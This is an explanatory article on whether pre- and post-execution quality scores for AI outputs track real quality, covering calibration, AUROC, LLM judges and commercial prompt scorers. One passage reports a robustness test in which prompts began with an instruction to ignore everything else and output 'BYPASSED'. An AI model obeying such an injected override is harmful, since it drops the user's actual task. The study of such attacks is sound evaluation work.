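# Quality scores on AI outputs: do scores given before and after a model runs track real quality?

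## What is a quality score, and what would it mean for one to track quality?

A quality score is a number given to an AI output, or to the request for it, as an estimate of how good the output is or will be. Coding assistants show one next to the program changes they propose. Companies that run chatbots have a second model grade the first model's answers because there are too many for people to read. Most of these outputs come from large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, including computer code.

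A pre-execution score is given before the model produces its output, based on the prompt, the task, or the model's internal activity as it reads them. A post-execution score is given after the grader sees the finished output. Very often this grader is a language model, usually called an LLM judge, that works from a written list of criteria called a rubric.

People act on these scores. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs*, a help page from an automated code review company, explains how to let the product approve low-risk changes that score five out of five without another human review. Whether this is wise depends on how many of the changes that score five are sound. Finding out requires an outcome label for each change, meaning an independent verdict such as a test result, an answer key or an expert's rating.

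Developers seldom publish a figure for how well a model's confidence matches its correctness. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every report included results on dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none included this figure.

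### One bug, from request to verdict

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that one of its functions, kernS, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this bug report as a well-posed task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, made up of 500 real requests from open-source projects. The AI system gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits that fixes the bug. Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that the system doesn't see the human developer's patch or the tests that decide whether its own patch passes. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped using the benchmark to measure leading models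 because of growing contamination, meaning that models have seen the tasks in training. The individual tasks are still clear examples of how a request, a patch and a verdict are related.

Before the run, a scorer can use the wording of the complaint, the existing code, and any record the model has on similar bugs. The kernS complaint is short, names the error and includes the input that triggers it, which all suggest an easy job. The developers who checked the benchmark for OpenAI made similar judgments by hand when they estimated how long each repair would take a programmer. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced a commercial version of this kind of scoring. Devin is a coding agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, editing files and running commands. It marks the issues in a company's tracker green, yellow or red before starting work on them, and rates its confidence again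 once it has a plan.

As the agent works, the files it opens, the error messages it gets and its unfinished edits provide more evidence. Once it has produced a patch, a human or machine reviewer can check whether the variable gets a value on every path through the function. The reviewer still can't see the hidden test, which for this bug is essentially one line requiring kernS to return the expression 2*x/(x-1) when given that text. The benchmark counts a bug as fixed only if two groups of tests pass: those that failed before the human repair and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after, which check that the rest of the library still works.

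Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates at all of these stages in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. The later estimates were not reliably more accurate, even though they were based on more information.

Scores given before and after a run also measure different things. Suppose an agent attempts the kernS bug ten times and three of the ten patches pass. Before the run, the inputs for all ten attempts are identical, so a scorer that works from those inputs has no basis for scoring one attempt higher than another. The best score it can give each attempt is 0.30. After the run, a perfect scorer would give the three passing patches 1 and the other seven 0. A pre-execution score can therefore help separate easy bugs from hard ones, but not successful attempts at the same bug from failed ones.

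### Probability, grade or ranking

A score such as 0.8 or four out of five may be a probability, a grade on a rubric, or only a position in a ranking, and you can't reliably tell which from its name.

If a model writes that it is 80% sure, we can check the claim by seeing whether about 80% of many outputs with that number are correct. As it writes, a model also assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives a probability for the whole text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat both the stated and the calculated number as forms of confidence and warn that one can match reality while the other does not. The probability of the whole text is the chance that the model writes exactly those words, so a correct answer with twenty equally natural phrasings will get a low number for each.

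Greptile's *Anatomy of a Review* describes a rubric grade called a "confidence score", which runs from 0 to 5. The product calculates it from the number and severity of the problems it finds, the complexity of the change, and how well the code fits the patterns in the rest of the codebase. A four means "minor polish needed" and comes with the advice to merge after small fixes. Despite the score's name, a four can't be read as an 80% chance of anything, because rubric grades aren't probabilities. Greptile adds that a three on a payments feature is more serious than a three on an internal script, so the right response to a grade also depends on what the code is for.

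Sometimes only the order of the scores is informative. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate their own finished answers from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other dimensions, including the effort a task took. An effort rating of 7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of success or failure, but the researchers could still test the ratings as a ranking by checking whether answers with higher effort ratings were wrong more often. Cognition's claim about its colour ratings is also a comparison. The company says a change rated green is twice as likely to be merged (accepted into the project's code) as one rated red. Merge rates of 80% and 40% would fit that claim, as would 10% and 5%.

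Anyone with good probabilities can sort outputs by them. Going the other way, from an order to probabilities, takes outcome labels.

### What "real quality" can mean

For the kernS bug, passing the tests is almost the same as being correct. Usually the two differ, and "quality" could then mean at least four things: correctness, passing the tests, an expert's approval, or usefulness to the person who asked.

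Where a correct answer exists, it is the cleanest standard. Question-answering benchmarks compare the output with a key, and mathematics benchmarks verify the final result. Programming benchmarks rely on tests, which can reject correct code and accept faulty code. One task in the original SWE-bench concerned a setting that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, accepted and then ignored. The hidden test required a warning with the exact wording developers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not see, so a sensible repair would fail. Brand and Denain point out that patches that pass may introduce new bugs the tests do not cover. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared test results with expert approval and found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025.

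The same scores can look like a decent measure of human approval or a useless one, depending on whose approval is measured. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two human panels' ratings of the same summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' ratings (1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation).

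Usefulness to the person who asked is the hardest aspect of quality to observe. The closest large-scale record of it comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, get answers from two anonymous systems and vote for one. A vote reflects what the user wanted, but also what they failed to notice. A claim that a score tracks quality is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the outcome label used to measure quality.

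### The measures

In a set of N outputs, output i has a score pᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome label yᵢ, which is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The base rate is the share of correct outputs, which equals the average of the yᵢ.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value q that it takes, a fraction q of the outputs with that value are correct. Real data rarely have enough outputs at each exact value, so researchers sort the scores into bins, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

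ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

where nₖ is the number of outputs in bin k, accₖ the share of them that are correct and confₖ their average score. Zero is perfect.

The overconfidence gap is cruder and keeps its sign. Kaddour and colleagues define it as the average estimate minus the base rate:

gap = (average of pᵢ) − (average of yᵢ)

A positive gap means the average score is higher than the actual success rate. A gap of zero is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because the errors can cancel out if scores are too high on half the outputs and too low on the other half.

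The Brier score is the average squared distance between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A scorer that always gives 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. In the long run, only the true probabilities minimise the Brier score, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting probabilities higher or lower than they believe.

Discrimination is the ability of a score to put correct outputs above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. The standard measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins. With n₊ correct and n₋ wrong outputs there are n₊ · n₋ such pairs, and

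AUROC = (W + ½T) / (n₊ · n₋)

where W counts the pairs in which the correct output scores higher and T the ties. The half credit for ties matters. The formula printed in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts outright wins alone, and on that formula a scorer that gives every output the same number would get 0, the mark of a perfectly backward ranking, when it deserves the 0.5 of a coin flip.

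The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it suits scores that aren't probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because models' self-reported scores are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative, whereas ECE and the Brier score treat a score of 0.8 as an 80% probability.

### Two scorers and ten patches

Three of the ten attempted patches for the bug discussed earlier are correct. Scorer A gives every patch 0.30, while Scorer B gives each correct patch 0.95 and each wrong one 0.85.

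| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 3 correct patches | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Score on the 7 wrong patches | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Average score | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | +0.58 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For Scorer A, all ten patches fall into one bin, where the average score and the success rate are both 0.30, so the calibration error is zero. The Brier score is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.21. All 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong patch are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

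Scorer B gives the three correct patches 0.95 and the seven wrong ones 0.85, which puts them in separate bins. The success rate is 1 in the top bin and 0 in the one below, so the scores differ from the success rates by 0.05 and 0.85. The average difference, weighted by bin size, is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.61. The Brier score is (3 × 0.05² + 7 × 0.85²) / 10, or about 0.51, which is about twice as bad as the 0.25 from always giving 0.5. But the correct patch scores higher in all 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong patch, so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0.

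Scorer A is good for planning. Someone deciding whether ten runs are worth their cost can use its accurate estimate that about three will succeed, but it doesn't help anyone decide which patch to merge. Scorer B is good for that choice instead, because a reviewer who starts at the top of its list finds the three good patches first.

Suppose a correct patch saves $100 of work and a wrong one does $100 of damage, so that merging pays whenever the chance of success is above one half. Someone who treats the scores as probabilities of success would merge nothing using Scorer A and gain nothing. Using Scorer B, they would merge all ten patches and lose $400. A cut-off of 0.90 on Scorer B's scores would earn them $300, but they can't find that cut-off from the scores alone. They need outcome labels, which recalibration uses for this purpose.

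A method that Murphy published in 1973, and that Bhattacharyya and colleagues apply to their self-ratings, makes the difference exact by splitting the Brier score:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + base rate × (1 − base rate)

In this formula, calibration error is squared and averaged over groups of outputs with the same score. Resolution measures how far the success rates of those groups spread around the base rate. The last term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both scorers. Scorer A has no calibration error and no resolution. Scorer B has the greatest resolution possible, 0.21, which cancels the last term, so its entire Brier score of 0.51 is calibration error. Changing its 0.95 scores to 1 and its 0.85 scores to 0 would reduce its Brier score to zero. Relabelling can't do this for Scorer A, because it gives every output the same score, 0.30.

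ECE should be read with more caution than the table suggests, because it depends on how the outputs are binned. If all ten patches go in one bin, Scorer B's error becomes 0.58, the same as its gap. Many researchers prefer bins that each hold the same number of outputs. With ten such bins, each patch would have its own, and Scorer A, which was perfectly calibrated under the earlier bins, would have an error of 0.42. Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify their choice of bins. Calibration also depends on the set of outputs being scored. If the agent were given easier bugs and solved six in ten, a constant score of 0.30 would be off by 0.30.

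*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives a more extreme example than Scorer B, a participant who reports 100% confidence on every correct response and 99% on every incorrect one, and so tells the two apart perfectly. Measurements of real models show milder versions. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, computed confidence from the probabilities that five open models assign to their own answers. One of them, Qwen3 4B, averaged an AUROC of 0.81 over seven tasks with a calibration error of 0.16. On trivia questions, Gemma3 4B's confidence was a fair guide to which answers to doubt but a bad guide to how many were wrong. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, with an AUROC of 0.78 and a calibration error of 0.41.

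### Why a good correlation between averages is not enough

Many claims that a score tracks quality rest on averages. A researcher takes a dozen models, averages the judge's scores for each, averages the human ratings for each, and finds that the two columns line up. Papers call this a system-level correlation. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) writes it as

r(system) = C(X̄, Ȳ)

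where C is a correlation, X̄ the list of average scores from one method, one average per model, and Ȳ the same list from the other. A sample-level correlation takes one task at a time, correlates the two sets of scores across the models' outputs on that task, and then averages over the n tasks:

r(sample) = (1/n) · Σᵢ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)

The first can be perfect while the score is useless, or worse, on single outputs. Take three models with four outputs each:

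| Model | Scores on correct outputs | Scores on wrong outputs | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Q | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| R | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The models' average scores rise in exact proportion to their share of correct outputs, so the system-level correlation is 1.0. Within each model, however, every wrong output scores higher than every correct one, which gives an AUROC of 0. Someone using the score would choose well between models, but would always choose wrongly between a correct and a wrong output from the same model. Pooling all twelve outputs hides this failure because the differences between models raise the AUROC to 0.58.

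Social scientists have known since 1950 that a relation between groups may not hold for the individuals in them. That year, as *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) recounts, the sociologist William S. Robinson compared immigration and literacy rates state by state and warned of this error.

Real scores are seldom inverted like the one in the table. More often they are noisy, and averaging reduces noise. Suppose users prefer system X to system Y on 70% of requests, and a judge reverses the users' verdict at random 35% of the time. The judge will then prefer X on 0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.35 = 56% of requests. Over enough requests, its majority verdict will match the users', even though 35% of its individual verdicts are wrong.

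Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five LLM judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems and checked the verdicts against the votes of the users who had asked the questions. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed only weakly with the votes on individual comparisons, with a kappa of 0.27. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is complete. But its ranking of the nine systems correlated with the users' ranking at 0.97. Part of the weak agreement may come from noise in the votes, since each comparison had only one.

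GPT-6 Luna, another of the judges, had a kappa of 0.05 and a rank correlation of 0.22. It favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did, and averaging doesn't remove a consistent error like this. Such errors can affect particular systems even when the overall correlation is high. *FindLink* (2026), which presents a model for assessing connections between scientific findings, compares a judge's average scores for twelve systems with those of reviewers. The averages correlate at 0.958, but one system averages 3.48 out of 5 from the reviewers and 2.25 from the judge.

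The same thing happens when the groups are prompts instead of models. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied the common practice of generating several answers to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Over 5,000 prompts with four answers each, the judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47. Landesberg then split every score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores lay between prompts. Some prompts got generally poor answers and others generally good ones, and the judge's scores largely matched the labels on which were which. That agreement doesn't help someone choose among four answers to the same prompt. The deviations alone correlated at 0.27, and picking the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of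 the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick.

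## Does a score on the prompt predict the quality of the answer?

Some products score the prompt without evaluating an answer. Their makers reason that a vague prompt gets a poor answer, so a low score can warn users before they pay for a run.

### How a prompt score is built

To produce a prompt score, a language model grades the prompt against a rubric. Most rubrics cover whether the prompt states the task clearly, names specific targets, gives the necessary background (context) and sets limits on the answer (constraints). The model awards points for each criterion, sometimes in a separate call for each one. Software then averages or adds up the points, converts the result to a grade, and warns the user or blocks the prompt if the grade is below a threshold.

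Some makers of prompt scorers cap the total if a prompt does badly on a single dimension. Smallest.ai, whose customers build voice agents, describes a scorer with 11 dimensions in *Score a prompt*. One call to Google's Gemini model analyses the prompt and a second call grades it. A weak mark for "information integrity" caps the total at 70, and a weak mark for the handling of variables and tools caps it at 50. "Good" starts at 75 on the company's grade scale, given in *prompt scoring*, so a prompt with either weakness can't earn that grade, however well it does on the other dimensions.

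Prompt Quality Score (PQS) is a commercial scorer for prompts of any kind. *Introducing PQS*, by its maker OnChainAIIntel, listed eight dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10. Four concerned the prompt: specificity, context, clarity and predictability. The other four were "output-side": completeness, relevancy, reasoning depth and faithfulness. Soon afterwards, OnChainAIIntel's *I built an npm middleware that scores your LLM prompts* presented a version that intercepts each prompt before it reaches the model and attaches a score and a letter grade. A developer sets a threshold, 10 out of 40 in the example, and decides whether a lower score triggers a warning, blocks the prompt or has no effect.

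The middleware post lists all eight dimensions again, although there is no output yet to judge for completeness or faithfulness. The maximum score is 40, so probably only the four prompt-side dimensions counted. A later version dropped the output-side dimensions and scored prompts out of 80 on clarity, specificity, context, constraints, output format, role, examples and step-by-step reasoning instructions. *Prompt Quality Score*, another description, sets the maximum at 100 and replaces the reasoning instructions with "evaluation criteria". A score of 30 could therefore be good or bad, depending on the version.

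### What the maker offers as evidence

OnChainAIIntel claims that precise instructions improve output quality more than the choice of model does. As proof, the launch post offers a side-by-side comparison in which the prompt "explain machine learning" scored 9 out of 40 and a rewritten version scored 35. But the text under "Optimized output" is the rewritten prompt itself, a request for definitions, examples and 400 to 600 words, so readers can't compare answers to the two prompts. The original prompt fell 31 points short of the maximum, and the rewrite gained 26 of those points. That fraction matches the advertised "+84% improvement", so this figure also describes only the prompt.

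A larger exercise, OnChainAIIntel's *I scored 500 AI prompts across 8 quality dimensions*, also doesn't show whether prompts with higher scores get better answers. It reports that 500 requests for software averaged 13.3 out of 80, where 8 is the lowest possible total. The scorer then rewrote the prompts to fix what its rubric had marked down, and the rewrites averaged 68.5 on the same rubric. OnChainAIIntel, which made the scorer, asserts that most teams get 10 to 30% of what their model can do, but it reports no outputs from either set of prompts. A rewriter that aims at a rubric will score well on it whether or not the answers improve.

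The maker still recommends acting on the score. Glama's *PQS*, the maker's entry in a tool directory, includes sample code that rejects every prompt scoring below 56 out of 80, on the grounds that such a prompt "will waste inference spend" (the cost of running the model). This rule would have blocked all 500 software prompts, since none earned a C or better. One of them, "Build a real-time collaborative text editor using React for the frontend", scored 14. To justify blocking it, the maker would need to know how often models fail on requests like this one and how much less often they fail on the rewrites.

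### PEEM

The most relevant research that OnChainAIIntel cites is *PEEM* (Prompt Engineering Evaluation Metrics), a framework by Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) that scores prompts and answers together on nine criteria. Three apply to the prompt: clarity and structure, linguistic quality, and fairness. Six apply to the answer: accuracy, coherence, relevance, objectivity, clarity and conciseness. A grading model (GPT-4o-mini by default) scores each criterion from 1 to 5 and gives a written reason. The prompt score averages the three prompt criteria, and the response score averages the other six.

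Hong and colleagues tested PEEM with five models on seven benchmarks: AG News (news classification), SST-2 (sentence sentiment), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks). Across the 35 pairs of model and benchmark, PEEM's average accuracy score had a rank correlation (a correlation between two orderings) of about 0.97 with the share of correct answers.

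This figure concerns the accuracy criterion for the answer, so it isn't evidence about the prompt score. It also compares averages, which can agree even when scores on single outputs are inaccurate. The template for grading answers includes the correct answer. A model can rank 35 averages well with that help, but someone using a prompt score has neither the correct answer nor an output to compare with it.

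The human study doesn't cover prompts either, so the three prompt criteria have no human check. Three graduate students in artificial intelligence rated 210 answers, all from Google's Gemma 2 9B, on the six response criteria. Overall, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with PEEM's. By criterion, the correlation ranged from 0.76 for conciseness to 0.35 for objectivity, where nearly every answer got top marks. The students also had the correct answers. They rated accuracy generously, giving an average of 4.57 out of 5 to a model that got about 62% of the benchmark questions right, although the sampled questions may have been easier than the rest.

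#### The prompt score depends on the answer

In PEEM's algorithm the grader receives both the prompt and the answer for every criterion, including the three that concern only the prompt. The effect is visible in the published averages. Prompts came from the benchmarks and didn't depend on the model, so all five models should get about the same prompt score on any one benchmark. The AG News results look like this:

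| Model | Correct answers | Prompt score | Response score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6% | 3.96 | 4.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.3% | 4.21 | 4.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.0% | 4.06 | 4.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5% | 4.46 | 4.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.2% | 4.41 | 4.70 |

The prompts score half a point higher when GPT-4o-mini answers them than when Llama does. On both sets of science questions, the prompt scores rank the five models in the same order as their accuracy does. The most likely explanation is that the grader scored a prompt higher when a good answer followed it.

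A prompt score that already reflects the answer can't count as a forecast of it, even if it correlates strongly with accuracy. The correlation across the 35 pairs, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.92. A fair test would hide the answers from the grader, and Hong and colleagues don't report one.

#### High response scores for wrong answers

The same table shows that wrong answers can get high response scores. Qwen classified only 56.3% of the news articles correctly, yet its answers averaged 4.75 out of 5. Even if every correct answer got a 5, the wrong ones would have averaged about 4.4. Gemini made far fewer mistakes but got a slightly lower score. Accuracy is only one of the six criteria. A neat, relevant, confident explanation of the wrong category can still score well on the other five, where Qwen averaged 4.89.

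Wrong answers sometimes scored high for accuracy too. Gemma solved 57.1% of the GSM8K problems and averaged 4.35 for accuracy, so its wrong answers must have averaged at least about 3.5, unless the automatic check rejected some correct ones. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's error analysis, where Hong and colleagues found only 8 wrong answers with an accuracy score of 4 or 5 among 700 outputs.

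#### Four rounds of rewriting

In the experiment that comes closest to testing the prompt score, a model repeatedly rewrote the prompts for Gemma, using PEEM's scores and explanations as feedback.

| Stage | AG News: correct answers | AG News: prompt score | SST-2: correct answers | SST-2: prompt score | GSM8K: correct answers | GSM8K: prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59.0% | 4.06 | 73.9% | 4.38 | 57.1% | 4.12 |
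| Round 1 | 65.8% | 4.29 | 79.2% | 4.52 | 60.2% | 4.27 |
| Round 2 | 70.1% | 4.45 | 83.0% | 4.66 | 62.8% | 4.41 |
| Round 3 | 74.3% | 4.61 | 86.1% | 4.79 | 63.9% | 4.56 |
| Round 4 | 78.6% | 4.78 | 89.4% | 4.91 | 65.3% | 4.70 |

Both numbers rise in every round, which is evidence that better instructions helped this model, but weaker evidence that the score measures prompt quality. The rewriting model had instructions to aim for the maximum score. The template for grading rewrites shows the original prompt beside the new one and includes a question about how much the new one has improved, which encourages a higher score. The grader that wrote the feedback also had the correct answers, and the procedure has no step to keep them out of its explanations.

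The size of the improvement is also unclear. Hong and colleagues report in the abstract that rewriting raises accuracy by up to 11.7 points, but their four-round table shows gains of 19.6 points on AG News, 15.5 on SST-2 and 8.2 on GSM8K. Another table gives final accuracies of 83.9% on AG News and 92.2% on SST-2, which would make the gains 24.9 and 18.3 points. In the text, they attribute the gains of 8.2 to 24.9 points to rewriting with scores alone, but in that table the gains come from rewriting with scores and explanations.

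The 11.7 points do match one difference in the tables. On GSM8K, Gemma scored 65.3% with PEEM's rewrites, while the best version of PRewrite, an earlier rewriting method, scored 53.6% in its own published test. But PRewrite raised the score by 23.7 points from 29.9%, while PEEM raised Gemma's by 8.2 points from 57.1%, so PEEM's lead comes from its higher starting point. PRewrite finished ahead on the other two benchmarks. OnChainAIIntel cites the 11.7 points in its launch post as support for PQS.

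### Which prompts get highly rated answers?

A more direct test is to have models answer thousands of prompts and check which features of the prompts are associated with good answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, using 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which four language models answer each prompt and GPT-4 rates every answer from 1 to 10. They compared each prompt's average rating with 55 features of its wording, such as length, grammar and share of numerals.

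Prompts with more varied vocabulary tended to get higher-rated answers, with a rank correlation of 0.26. Longer prompts tended to get lower-rated ones (−0.27), as did prompts with more numerals (−0.23) and prompts with more of the line breaks and spacing found in lists and code blocks (−0.31). A simple statistical model using all the features could separate prompts in the top quarter of ratings from those in the bottom quarter with an AUROC of 0.80, well above chance, although leaving out the middle half of the prompts makes the task easier.

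These results run in the wrong direction for a rubric that rewards detail and structure, but they don't show that detail makes answers worse. People write long prompts for complicated tasks, and complicated tasks get worse answers. Length can also create false patterns. Zhang and colleagues measured vocabulary as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, a ratio that falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. Once they controlled for length, the correlation with vocabulary dropped from 0.26 to 0.02, and the correlations for formatting and numerals shrank to −0.20 and −0.14.

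They then checked whether the pattern depended on using GPT-4 as the judge. On 2,000 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness, the correlations were in the same direction but mostly weaker. After they controlled for length, numerals were the only feature they rechecked that still correlated with lower ratings (−0.12). Numerals often indicate that the task involves calculation, so the correlation that held in both checks may reflect the difficulty of the task more than how well someone wrote the prompt.

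Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini 500 UltraFeedback prompts without the answers and asked it to predict the answers' ratings, which is what a prompt scorer is supposed to do. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about zero with the real ratings. Its AUROC for telling the top quarter from the bottom quarter was 0.48, and 0.46 when it first saw ten examples with their ratings. A newer and larger model might do better, but PEEM uses GPT-4o-mini as its default grader.

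### The same question, prompted in different ways

Comparing prompts for different tasks confuses the effect of a prompt's wording with the effect of the task's difficulty. Researchers can separate the two by asking a model the same question in several ways. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How to Edit*, assembled 11,530 prompts for questions in law, science and everyday reasoning. Some came from standard templates, a model wrote others in six styles, and the rest combined parts of existing prompts. They ran each prompt ten times on Llama 3 8B and counted it as good if more than half of the runs gave the correct answer.

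They then asked which of eight common measures best predicted a good prompt. Three were rubric grades of the kind commercial scorers use: clarity, specificity and coherence. The others came from the model's behaviour. One of these, query entropy, measures how much the model's answers vary when it gets the question with no added prompt:

H = − Σₐ p(a) · ln p(a)

where p(a) is the share of runs that give answer a. If all ten runs agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is 0.69.

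Query entropy, which measures how uncertain the model already was about the question underlying the prompt, contributed the most to the predictions, at 30.9% of the total. The consistency of the answers across runs with the prompt was second, at 20.2%. The three rubric grades, specificity (6.8%), clarity (6.1%) and coherence (4.9%), together contributed less than either of those measures.

Measures like these require running the model, so Chen and colleagues trained another copy of Llama to predict success from the text of the question and prompt alone. Its predictions were correct for 83.7% of the prompts set aside for testing. This is the best result for a score based on text alone, but it's hard to interpret because they don't report what share of the prompts succeeded. If 80% had failed, a scorer that always predicted failure would have been right 80% of the time. They also split the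 data by prompt rather than by question, and each question had several prompts, so the same question could appear in both training and testing. The scorer could therefore do well by memorizing which questions Llama usually answers correctly.

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) covers the harder problem of predicting which rewordings of a question a model will answer correctly. Its dataset contains different wordings of each trivia question that all ask for the same information, so a scorer can't succeed just by spotting easy topics. Existing prediction methods did not fully account for how the changes in wording affected the models' responses.

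There is also little support for scoring prompts by adding up points across a long rubric. *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?* (Do, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 150 papers and blog posts and lists 21 recommended properties of prompts, from politeness to worked examples. The benefits varied with the model and the task. In the paper's own experiments on reasoning tasks, improving one property often helped more than improving several at once, whereas a rubric total rises with each extra property.

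Chen and colleagues' results also bear on OnChainAIIntel's claim that the prompt matters more than the model. They compared five methods of improving prompts, including their own. On a legal classification task, the best method raised Llama 3 8B's score from 55% to 70%, but GPT-4o scored 83% without an improved prompt. They conclude that the gap between models is larger than the gain from any prompt method on every dataset, but their results don't fully support this. GPT-4o's lead was larger than Llama's best gain on only four of the seven tasks for which they report Llama's results with improved prompts. On two of the other three, GPT-4o scored lower than Llama even before the prompts were improved. With about 100 test questions per task, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but neither the prompt nor the model matters more in every case.

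### Missing information and missing ability

De Martino, Broccia and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompting to Engineering*, distinguish the quality of a prompt as a document from the quality of its output. Their research agenda came from a workshop discussion among six people, so it is a proposal, not a finding, but it fits the measurements. A prompt can be a complete, well-organised specification of a task that the model can't do.

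It is reasonable to use a prompt score to detect missing information. Hong and colleagues deleted the numbers from GSM8K problems, leaving questions about a ship that travels at "    miles per hour", and the prompt score fell by 1.48 points on the five-point scale. A reader can tell from the prompt alone that this question has no answer. But graders differ in how sensitive they are to flaws in a prompt. When the researchers added contradictions to prompts, GPT-4o-mini's prompt scores fell by 0.73 on average and Gemma's fell by 0.05.

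A clearly worded prompt can still make a senseless request. Hong and colleagues also tested prompts that began with an instruction to ignore everything else and output "BYPASSED", followed by the original questions. Across all benchmarks, the average prompt score rose by 0.73 while the response score fell by 0.93. The rise came from the two classification benchmarks, where the original prompt was text with no instructions, so adding even a hostile instruction seemed to improve its structure.

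A prompt alone doesn't show whether a model can do the task. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B solved 31% and GPT-4o solved 81% without improved prompts. A scorer given only the prompts must make the same forecast for both models. A forecast of 56% would be 25 points too high for Llama and 25 points too low for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues report no results with improved prompts for Llama on MATH500 because most of its errors came from an inability to do the calculations. A useful forecast needs information about the model, such as its past results or its own estimate of its chances.

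The alternative is to run the prompt on a few cases with known answers. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) treats each run as a coin toss and estimates the unknown chance of success from the results. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at first, five successes in five runs still leave a 5% chance that the true rate is below 61%. After fifty successes in fifty runs, there is a 5% chance that it is below 94%. A few passed tests are more reassuring for ordinary code than for a prompt, because code tends to work either almost always or almost never, while a prompt's success rate can lie anywhere in between.

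## Can a model forecast its own success before it starts?

One way to include information about the model in a forecast is to have the model make the forecast. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing any answer. The models did this well, but their probabilities were less reliable on new kinds of task. Researchers now get such forecasts either by asking a model for its chance of success or by training a small predictor on the model's internal activity after it has read the prompt.

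### Asking the model

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and had to reply with only a percentage. The prompt included a warning that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The same model separately wrote the code, which was tested for correctness.

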